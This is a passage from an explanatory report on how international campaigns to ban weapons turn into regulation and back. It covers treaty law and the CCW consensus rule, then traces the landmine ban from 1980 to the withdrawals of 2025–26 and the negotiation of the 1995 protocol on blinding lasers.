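# When campaigns to ban a technology turn into campaigns to manage it

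## What a ban, a pause and regulation each forbid

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies by international agreement since at least 1868, when states meeting in St Petersburg renounced certain exploding bullets. Some later agreements forbid a weapon or substance outright, while others allow its use under conditions. A campaign to abolish a technology may end with rules for managing it, and rules that disappoint people may be replaced by a ban some years later. Since the mid-1990s, much of the pressure has come from civil society groups working with sympathetic governments. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, names the landmine campaign of 1992 as the model for later ones. People now disagree in the same way about artificial intelligence, with some wanting developers to stop building more capable models and others wanting them to continue under safety conditions.

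Comparing such cases takes some care with words, because two rules that both go by the name "ban" can forbid quite different things.

### Five acts a rule can forbid

A rule can forbid developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using a weapon, and it can forbid any one of these without the others. Treaty titles often show which ones are forbidden. The full name of the 1972 convention on biological weapons, cited in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026), covers their "Development, Production and Stockpiling". The title omits use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden. The first article of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but does not ban developing, making or storing them.

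A ban forbids some or all acts involving a technology, whatever precautions a party takes. Regulation permits the technology under conditions, such as limits on design, place, quantity or use, and can be as strict as a ban or stricter.

Suppose engineers invent a shell that releases a choking smoke. One treaty, the Smoke Ban, forbids armies to fire the shell in war but lets them build and store as many as they like. Another, the Smoke Rules, lets an army fire the shell at military targets but limits it to 200, kept in a single depot where foreign inspectors count them every month. When war breaks out, an army under the Smoke Ban may have 50,000 shells and only its own promise not to fire them, while an army under the Smoke Rules has at most 200.

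The Smoke Ban still has advantages. Outsiders can often see when an army breaks a ban on use, because it happens on the battlefield, whereas a limit on stocks is worth little without inspections or some other way to verify compliance. A ban on use can also strengthen the stigma against a weapon, the shared judgement that using it is disgraceful, which may restrain even armies outside the treaty.

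A ban's timing is separate from which acts it forbids. The ICRC counts the 1868 declaration and the laser protocol among the most successful weapons bans because states agreed to them before the weapons reached the battlefield. Both agreements forbade use but not development. States that had not yet fielded the weapons gave up rather little by signing, which makes the good record of compliance less surprising.

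### Pauses, conditional permission and phase-outs

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop, with or without a stated condition for ending it. Some people want a pause for its own sake, and others want it to keep the situation from changing while negotiators work. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports a call for a moratorium in the 2020 round of UN talks held by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The moratorium would have covered the development and use of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, while states negotiated a treaty. A pause with no exit condition can end on a fixed date or through neglect, or last so long that it amounts to a ban.

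Conditional permission lets an activity continue as long as certain conditions hold. On paper it can set the same requirement as a pause with an exit condition, that work proceed only if the safeguards are effective, but the default is different. A pause keeps work stopped until somebody shows that the safeguards are good enough, while conditional permission usually lets work continue until somebody shows that they are not. When the evidence is thin, or nobody has the authority to judge it, the default determines whether work goes ahead. Some permissions, such as licences for new medicines, require proof in advance, which makes them similar to a pause.

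A phase-out allows a shrinking amount of something until a set date and none after that, so it starts as regulation and ends as a ban. The delay gives users time to find substitutes, but also lets opponents of the ban try to push the date back.

### Four points at which a case can shift

A case can move between ban and regulation in what campaigners demand, what negotiators are considering, what law states adopt, and what states or firms do in practice. Any one of these can change without the others.

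In the smoke shell example, suppose campaigners demand abolition throughout. Negotiators want a major artillery power to join, so they draft a text that forbids firing the shells only near towns. Delegates at the treaty conference then lose patience with the artillery power and adopt a full ban on use. The artillery power stays out, but scraps its shells five years later because it has found something more accurate. The campaigners' demand never changed, the treaty was stricter than the draft, and the biggest change in practice happened in a country the treaty never bound. Someone who looked only at the treaty would wrongly credit it with that country's decision to scrap its shells.

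### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for treaties between states, though a particular treaty can replace many of them. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording, and states then sign it. Signing most weapons treaties does not bind a state to their terms, but the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A state becomes bound by ratifying the treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

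The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, which for the laser protocol meant 20. Hungary was the twentieth to ratify, on 30 January 1998, and the protocol was due to take effect six months later, according to a Red Cross press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Conference delegates had adopted the text in October 1995, so even an uncontroversial ban took almost three years to become law.

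A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state. Under the Vienna rules, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty may forbid reservations altogether. A reservation also changes the other parties' obligations towards the state that made it. If a party to the Smoke Ban reserves the right to fire smoke shells at anyone who fires them first, the other parties gain the same right against that party, so between that party and the others the ban forbids only first use.

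States can often leave a treaty more easily than campaigners would like. Many treaties let a state withdraw after a notice period. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that has left has no further duties under the treaty, but customary law, the general practice that states accept as law, still binds it. States that never joined have no duties under the treaty.

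### The CCW and the consensus rule

Many of the arguments over particular weapons take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and which entered into force in 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

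The main convention holds only general provisions. The rules on weapons are in protocols attached to it, an arrangement that lets states add new protocols for future weapons, as the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* points out. Any party may propose one. There are five so far:

- Protocol I forbids the use of weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which states amended in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps.
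- Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions.

The CCW thus contains both bans and regulation, and none of its five protocols forbids making or holding a weapon. States can choose which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when they join. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties as of March 2025, of which 121 had accepted Protocol I and only 99 Protocol V.

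Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting. Delegates also adopted the CCW itself and its first three protocols by consensus, according to a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

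In November 2026, the CCW's parties considered opening negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, and the outcome showed how much the choice of decision rule matters. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. If all 128 parties voted, a two-thirds majority would be 86. Opposition from a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to keep the negotiations from opening.

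Consensus also lets objectors change the wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text on the screen at about two in the morning that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but JURIST reports the same result. Experts will elaborate an instrument over two years, and states will decide later whether it is binding.

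Disarmament campaigners complain in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* that states have systematically used consensus as a veto, and they want to move the talks to another forum. A state's veto stops all the others from making rules inside the CCW, even though those rules would not bind a state that stayed out. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. There is also a practical case for keeping the major powers in the talks, because rules on a weapon achieve less when the armies that own most of it are not covered. The November result does little to support that case, since the major powers took part and the outcome bound nobody.

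### Unnecessary suffering and distinction

Weapons bans usually rest on one of two principles in the law of war. One, the principle of unnecessary suffering, protects combatants by forbidding weapons that injure them more than military aims require. The ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering* describes it as a balance between humanity and military necessity, and gives as examples weapons that inevitably cause serious permanent disability or death. Nearly everyone accepts the principle in the abstract, but Killingsworth and McCormack (2024), in *Protecting Warfighters from Superfluous Injury and Unnecessary Suffering*, warn that this agreement can easily hide disagreement about what the rule means. How much suffering is "unnecessary" depends on what a less cruel weapon could have achieved.

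The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military targets from civilian objects. The ICRC explains that the law forbids a weapon altogether, as indiscriminate by nature, if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires, but that if a careful user can direct it, only particular attacks with it are illegal. Much of the disagreement over whether to ban or regulate a weapon is about which description fits it. People who think the harm is inherent in the weapon ask for a ban, while people who blame careless use ask for rules about where, when and under whose supervision an army may use it.

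Concern about unnecessary suffering does not always lead to a ban, even though fences and warning signs cannot make a wound less cruel. It did lead to one in Protocol I. But the ICRC also traces the limits on incendiary weapons to unnecessary suffering, and Protocol III protects only civilians from those weapons, not soldiers. After weighing military usefulness against the risks, states have also written treaties against weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully under the two principles.

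### Eleven cases

The movement has gone in both directions, and not always at the same one of the four points.

| Case | Starting demand | Legal outcome | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Ban on mines that a person sets off | Limits in 1980 and 1996, ban in 1997 | Regulation to ban; some states later left |
| Blinding lasers | Ban on lasers that blind people | 1995 ban on use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | Ban to narrower ban |
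| Cluster munitions | Moratorium, then a ban | 2008 ban with a definition that leaves out some types | Pause to ban with exemptions |
| Chemical weapons | Ban on use | 1925 ban on use; 1993 ban on making and holding as well, with inspections | Narrow ban to wide ban |
| Submarines | Abolition | Rules in 1930 and 1936 on attacking merchant ships | Ban to regulation |
| Nuclear weapons | Elimination under international control | 1968 treaty against their spread; 2017 ban without the nuclear-armed states | Ban to regulation, with a partial ban later |
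| Gene splicing | Pause on certain experiments | US research guidelines in 1976 | Pause to regulation |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Limits on production and use | Cuts agreed in 1987, end dates added later | Regulation to phase-out |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban before armies deploy them | No treaty; drafting mandate for 2027–28 | Demand moved from a ban to a mix of bans and rules |
| Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) | Six-month pause in training | No binding pause | Demand moved from a pause to a joint slowdown |
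| Conditional scaling (building more capable AI only with set safety measures in place) | Company promises to pause if safety measures fell behind | No law requiring such a pause | Conditional pause to looser company policy |

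## Landmines: how a change of forum produced a ban, and how states later left it

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it, and it can still explode decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. Armies valued such mines because they were cheap and slowed an attacker. States first regulated them under the CCW, in 1980 and again in 1996, and then banned them in 1997 through a treaty they negotiated outside it. Five states have since left that treaty. Mines that only a vehicle sets off have stayed legal.

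### The 1980 protocol and the campaign of 1992

The original Protocol II set rules for where and how armies could lay mines. Armies could not aim mines at civilians or place them indiscriminately, and they had to record the position of minefields they planned in advance. An army that scattered mines from aircraft or artillery had to record where the mines fell or fit them with a device to disable them once they had served their purpose.

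According to a Polish explanatory note on the legal site Inforlex, the protocol did not apply to wars inside a single country, did not forbid mines that detectors cannot find, and left states free to supply mines to anyone. The first gap was large because some of the heaviest mining of the 1980s took place in civil wars such as those in Angola and Mozambique. Even where the rules did apply, they depended on people maintaining maps and fences for years after the fighting.

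In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) to seek a total ban. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger* names them as Handicap International, Medico International, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG). None was especially large or rich, but hundreds of organisations in more than 60 countries came to support them.

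According to a timeline from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017), the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in 1993 France did the same and asked for a conference to review the CCW. The French request gave campaigners a negotiation to influence, though any party could block the result. In 1994 the president of the ICRC, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a total ban.

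### What the 1996 protocol required

The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. Delegates agreed to ban blinding lasers within weeks but could not agree on mines, and they did not finish until 3 May 1996, in Geneva. The text they adopted, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), extended the rules to civil wars but still allowed anti-personnel mines. Most of its technical rules address two reasons mines kill civilians long after a war: clearance teams cannot find them, and they stay active.

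To make mines easier to find, the protocol forbids the use of anti-personnel mines that give a common detector a weaker signal than eight grams of iron in a single lump. Manufacturers had to build the metal into mines produced after 1 January 1997, but armies could attach it to older mines before laying them.

The rules on working life apply to all anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, and to hand-laid ones outside marked areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, 1,000 are still intact after 30 days and ten still work after 120, so the back-up has to disable 99% of the mines that failed to destroy themselves.

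Hand-laid mines with no such mechanism remained legal inside a marked perimeter, as long as soldiers monitored the area, a fence or similar barrier kept civilians out, and the army cleared the mines before it left. An army that lost the ground to an enemy attack no longer had to meet these conditions. Mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees could remain unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stayed nearby and kept civilians away.

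States could also put off the hardest requirements, which covered the metal content of older mines and self-destruction and self-deactivation. A government that could not comply at once could declare a delay of up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998, so until December 2007 at the latest. States could not keep exporting the mines concerned during the delay.

### Why consensus led to technical standards

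Governments came to the conference with different stockpiles. The United States already had self-destructing mines and could accept a rule requiring them. China and Russia held large numbers of older mines and did not want to replace them quickly. Either side could block the text, so the conference adopted a standard that suited states with self-destructing mines and gave exemptions and delays to those with older ones. Belarus was among the states that took the delay, and its 2004 declaration is in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

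The same forum later failed to agree even on standards. In 2006 CCW experts were working on a possible protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines, and the two most disputed issues were again how detectable a mine should be and how long it should stay active. The coordinator left both out of his first draft because he saw no possible consensus on them, according to his report in UNODA's document library. The talks did not lead to a new protocol.

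*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes "widespread dismay" when the 1996 conference closed. Maslen and Herby were hardly neutral, since both were on the ICRC's delegation to the later treaty talks. But around forty governments already supported a total ban, and the new protocol, in their words, "fell far short" of one.

In its favour, the protocol brought in the states with the largest arsenals. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted it, and none of them has joined the 1997 ban.

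### The Ottawa process

As the 1996 conference ended, Canada's ambassador announced that his government would host a strategy meeting for states that supported a total ban. Maresca (2009), also of the ICRC, recounts that fifty governments actively supported the meeting, held in Ottawa that October, and that the participants committed to concluding a ban treaty as early as possible. At the closing session, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all countries to return and sign one before the end of 1997, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. He had consulted few allies beforehand, and his deadline left 14 months to write and agree on a treaty.

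Some governments, including the United States at first, preferred the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for arms control treaties. It too worked by consensus, and in 1997 its members could not agree to open negotiations on mines.

Governments chose whether to join the Ottawa process, and the condition for taking part became stricter as the talks went on. Representatives of 111 countries discussed a first draft in Vienna in February 1997, and some of them had no intention of signing. At a meeting in Brussels in June, supporters issued a declaration in favour of a total ban. Only governments that endorsed it could take part fully in the final negotiations in Oslo in September, while the rest could attend as observers. The full participants had therefore already agreed to a ban and had only its terms left to negotiate.

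The voting rule also changed, allowing delegates in Oslo to decide by a two-thirds majority if they could not agree. About ninety states took part fully, so a government needed roughly thirty others to block a proposal, whereas in the CCW it could block one alone. The delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997 without a vote, but the rule probably still mattered, because a government that knew it could be outvoted had less reason to hold out.

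The treaty, reprinted in full in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", or to help anyone else do so. A party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear mined land under its control within ten, though other parties can extend the clearance deadline. It may keep a small number of mines to train clearance teams. The treaty does not allow reservations.

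The definition became stricter too. The 1996 protocol covers mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and critics worried that a government might claim that a mine had some other primary purpose. The 1997 treaty leaves out "primarily", but it allows anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tampers with it.

In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

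### The exceptions the United States wanted

In 1994 President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, but the United States did not decide to take part in the Oslo talks until August 1997, a few weeks before they began. Its delegation asked for several changes to the draft treaty.

The United States wanted to keep using mines in South Korea, where defence plans relied on them to slow a North Korean invasion. Other delegations expected that an exception for one border would lead other states to ask for their own. Peace Magazine (1997) counted the absence of "geographic or other exceptions" among the treaty's main achievements.

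In a second request, the United States asked for the treaty to treat some of its anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices. American weapons scattered these mines together with anti-vehicle mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines. The United States had a point about consistency, since the draft already exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which several European armies owned. But a passer-by could set off the American anti-personnel mines without touching an anti-vehicle mine, so most delegates considered them the kind of weapon they had come to ban.

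The delegation also asked for more time. It proposed either that states could put off some obligations for nine years, the same period as in the 1996 protocol, or that the treaty should take effect only after sixty states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under the second option, China or Russia could have kept the treaty from ever taking effect by not ratifying it.

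It also asked for stronger verification and a right to withdraw, even in wartime, when a state's supreme national interests were at stake. Most delegations did not want a ban that states could leave as soon as they went to war. The parties settled for verification through annual reports and, if a majority agreed, fact-finding missions of up to nine experts.

The conference gave the Americans an extra day to find a compromise. On 17 September they withdrew their proposals, and Clinton announced the United States would not sign. He emphasised the transition period and the mixed anti-vehicle systems, and said he could not put American soldiers at risk.

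Inside the CCW, these objections would have led to weaker rules for everyone or no new rules. In Oslo they kept one state, the United States, out of the treaty. Its absence hurt the treaty considerably, because it was a leading military power and gave other holdouts a respectable example to cite.

### How campaigners changed the view of mines

Armies had far more to give up with landmines than with blinding lasers. They had used landmines since the mid-nineteenth century, as Williams notes in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. Williams, who coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, found it remarkable that states were giving up a weapon with such a long history. According to an ICRC guide to the treaty, states had never before agreed to ban completely a weapon already in widespread use.

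In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price asks how groups outside government could have changed what states thought they needed for their security. He chose landmines because they were a hard case for his theory. Scholars had studied how campaigners shaped policy on human rights or the environment, but mostly assumed that states decided for themselves which weapons they needed.

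According to Price, campaigners first made mines a political issue by collecting figures and stories about civilian casualties, which armies had seldom counted. They built a network that included surgeons, clearance workers and sympathetic officials. They also attached the demand for a ban to rules that governments already accepted, a step Price calls "grafting". A government that agreed it must not attack civilians had to explain how it could use a weapon that explodes under soldiers and children alike.

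The last method was to reverse the burden of proof. Critics previously had to show that a useful weapon caused too much harm, but campaigners now asked defence ministries to show that anti-personnel mines were useful enough to justify the harm. Many ministries had no study to offer as evidence.

In 1996 the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, for which a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, examined 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no case in which anti-personnel mines had decided a war's outcome. They could help in some situations, but only if an army marked them, watched over them and covered them with fire, which armies at war often did not do. More than fifty serving or retired officers endorsed the findings.

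The study persuaded many governments, though its standard for military usefulness was demanding. Few single weapons decide wars, and a commander may want mines that delay an attack by an hour even if they don't affect who wins. The ICRC had also called for a ban before it commissioned the study. Russian minefields, a harder case for the study's conclusion, did much to slow Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, although anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, account for a large part of that effect.

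Price's account works best for states that saw little need for the mines. Canada or Belgium could change their minds without giving up much. Finland, which has a long land border with Russia, did not join until 2012, after many years of hearing the same arguments. Krause (2014) compares several security campaigns in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* and lists uncertainty about policy among the conditions for success, along with a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. By 1996 many defence ministries were uncertain whether anti-personnel mines were worth keeping.

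### Whether the ban restrained states that never joined

The most obvious complaint about the treaty is that the states most likely to use mines did not join it. Iran, Israel, Myanmar and both Koreas stayed out, as did the five large powers that accepted only the 1996 protocol.

The political scientist Adam Bower gives the best-developed reply in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argues that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it by changing what other governments regard as acceptable. A holdout may then avoid using the weapon, or feel obliged to justify using it. Some evidence supports this. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines had almost stopped by the 2000s. The United States used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, but used only a single munition over the next three decades, in Afghanistan in 2002. China has for years voted for the annual UN resolution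 that supports the treaty.

Some of this would have happened without the treaty. The American and French export bans came years before it, so the treaty cannot have caused them, though the campaign may have. After 1991 the United States mostly fought wars in which its forces were advancing or patrolling, and mines would have endangered its own soldiers. It is hard to know whether it would have used them if it had been defending a long front against a large army.

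Ukraine has been doing that since 2022, and the restraint weakened. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine under what it called a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Bower's theory would predict this wording, since the administration presented the step as a departure from a rule. It still sent the mines, even though Ukraine's treaty obligations forbade it to accept them.

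Russia shows the limits of the argument more clearly. It accepted the 1996 protocol, never joined the ban, and has used mines widely in Ukraine. The treaty seems to have discouraged states outside it from using or selling mines when they had no urgent need of them, but to have had little effect when they thought they needed them urgently.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the treaty before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

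The withdrawal clause required the five governments to notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and to explain their reasons in full. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months run out stays a party until the conflict ends. The five governments therefore had a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

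UN News (2025) reports that all five cited how much the security situation in their region had changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argued that they might face an army that used mines freely while they could not, and that they wanted every available means of defence. Because the treaty banned reservations, they had no milder option than withdrawal, such as staying in but reserving the right to lay mines only on their own soil and only after an invasion. If the negotiators had allowed such reservations, some of the five might have stayed, but the treaty would then have allowed mines in the situation where armies most want to use them.

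Legally, the five states have gone from a ban back to regulation. They remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they lay must still be detectable, and must either stop working after a set time or lie in fenced and guarded areas.

Campaigners replied mainly by pointing to the long-term consequences. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, said in a Landmine Monitor press release (2025) that clearing mined land and helping new victims could take decades and enormous resources. Common Dreams (2025) reports that Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, urged governments to speak out against further departures and said that "turning back is not an option". In November 2026 the vice-president of the ICRC called for condemnation of any use of anti-personnel mines by anyone, in any circumstances. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked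 states to recommit to ending the mines' production, use and transfer, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

These replies do not really answer the five governments' main claim, that mines might help to prevent or slow an invasion. A government that fears losing its territory may accept that clearing the mines will take decades. Blagden's objection is stronger. He argues that anti-personnel mines add little to what other weapons can do, though the war in Ukraine has made that harder to argue in Poland or Finland.

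### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because it was already at war. In 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending its implementation of the treaty. According to UN News, the government claims that it can suspend certain obligations while it fights an international armed conflict.

The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty at their meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. In their final report, they affirmed that the treaty does not allow a party to suspend its operation, and called on Ukraine to engage further with them. According to Mine Action Review (2026), which monitors mine clearance, Ukraine had still not given formal notice of withdrawal by August 2026. Any notice would not take effect until the war with Russia ended.

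The parties' legal argument is strong, because the negotiators considered and refused a right to leave in wartime, and a right to suspend would have much the same effect. But the parties cannot force Ukraine to comply. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a report on the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, includes Ukraine among the countries whose forces have been using anti-personnel mines.

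### American policy since December 2025

The United States has never joined the treaty, but it has changed its policy on mines several times. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted American use to the defence of South Korea, the exception the delegates in Oslo had refused to write into the treaty. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, rescinded that policy in a memo. Arms Control Today could not establish whether the Trump administration had continued the transfers of mines to Ukraine.

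A government can withdraw a voluntary restriction of this kind in a day without explaining why. The five European states had to give reasons and wait six months before leaving the treaty, and in most of them parliament voted on the decision. This procedure gave other governments and campaigners time to object, though the five states still left.

### The latest figures on use and casualties

Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that this was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Civilians made up about 84% of the casualties.

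Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. New use explains part of it, above all in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country. Syria came second with 1,602, an increase of more than half. The main cause there was old contamination, which people encountered as they returned home after the Assad government fell. The five withdrawals can have contributed almost nothing to the total, because the first took effect only in the last week of the year.

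The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so it is a poor measure of how well the ban is working. Figures by type of weapon are more useful. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) gives 1,540 casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, caused 2,077 casualties that year.

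The 2026 Monitor found new landmine use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries. None of the five states that withdrew from the treaty is on the list. Lebanon joined as they left, so the treaty now has 162 members, down from 166 a year earlier.

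## Blinding lasers and cluster munitions: how the definition decides what is banned

The mine ban became stricter when its negotiators dropped the word "primarily" from the definition. Much of the hard bargaining in the campaigns against blinding lasers and cluster munitions was also about definitions, and each campaign ended in a treaty that people call a ban. The 1995 laser protocol left armies free to use almost every laser they already relied on. The 2008 cluster munition treaty covers nearly all the cluster munitions that armies then owned, but leaves out a few newer types that some of the negotiating states had bought.

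A government that wants to keep part of a technology can often do so without opposing a ban. It can ask for the ban to cover only weapons built for a particular purpose, or only injuries above a certain severity. It can also ask for side effects to be exempt, or for a definition that excludes its own weapons. Campaigners can still announce a ban, but the treaty's title will not show these limits.

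### Two decades of indifference to blinding lasers

Armies use lasers mainly to measure distances and to mark targets for guided weapons. A strong enough beam can also burn the retina of anyone looking towards it, and surgeons cannot repair the damage.

Sweden first proposed restrictions on laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Governments discussing the law of war in the 1970s treated lasers as one of several future weapons. They seemed much less urgent than napalm, which had already caused terrible burns in Vietnam, so the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had no protocol on lasers.

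In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference, proposing a resolution to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer involved in the later treaty talks, recalls that a few interested states opposed the wording and that most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

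The ICRC then searched military journals, found that armies did seem to be developing such lasers, and held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, they discussed whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons and whether existing law already banned them. The second covered the physics and the medicine. The third compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of any new rule argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. The US Army's chief lawyer took this position in a 1988 opinion, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*.

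The argument is serious, since the law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy dead. But an army with blinding lasers would still have rifles, so many of the people it blinded would be extra casualties rather than people it would otherwise have killed. A blinding laser would also cause a lifelong disability nearly every time it worked, whereas many bullet wounds heal. The ICRC also expected the weapons to spread quickly, because they were small arms that a soldier could carry.

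The last meeting brought together 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding with lasers, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW. The idea made no progress until 1993, when France asked for the conference to review the mine rules. Sweden then pressed the other parties to allow for new protocols, but most were reluctant because they did not want a distraction from mines.

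### How the United States came to support a ban

By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed one. American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was lawful, according to Human Rights Watch. Michael Matheson of the State Department told delegates that the difficulties a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so the United States alone could have blocked the protocol.

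Two new weapons made the issue harder to dismiss. At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser whose sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam optical sights, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.

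Perry announced a new policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened. The Pentagon would prohibit the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and support negotiations to do the same. Most of the announcement was a defence of other lasers, described as "absolutely vital" to the American military. In Vienna, the US delegation proposed Perry's phrase as the definition, and nearly all of it is in the protocol. Within nine months, the United States had gone from opposing any ban to supporting one whose limits it had largely written.

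### Forbidding blinding or forbidding a weapon

The first proposals had been broader. In August 1994 Sweden suggested banning the use of laser beams against people when serious damage to their eyesight was intended or expected. The ICRC's version began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Either text would have covered any laser that a soldier used against someone's eyes, whatever it was built for.

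Suppose a soldier discovers that a laser rangefinder blinds people at close range, and uses it to blind enemy sentries. A ban on blinding as a method of warfare would forbid this, but a ban on lasers designed to blind would not, because the rangefinder was designed to measure distance.

The draft that experts sent to the conference contained both bans, along with an exception for accidental blinding. Britain and France feared that the ban on the method would expose soldiers to war crimes charges if they blinded someone by accident. Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, and that this would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals. Germany proposed forbidding commanders from ordering blinding, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who acted on his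 own initiative. The United States refused to accept the phrase "method of warfare" because the same words had caused it problems in the chemical weapons treaty of 1993.

The committee's chairman set aside only four half-days for the protocol because mines were the conference's main business. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met privately and settled on a milder rule, which they presented to the other delegations as the only possible one. Under this rule, states must take "all feasible precautions", including training, to keep their lasers from permanently blinding people. Fifteen states said they would have preferred a stricter protocol.

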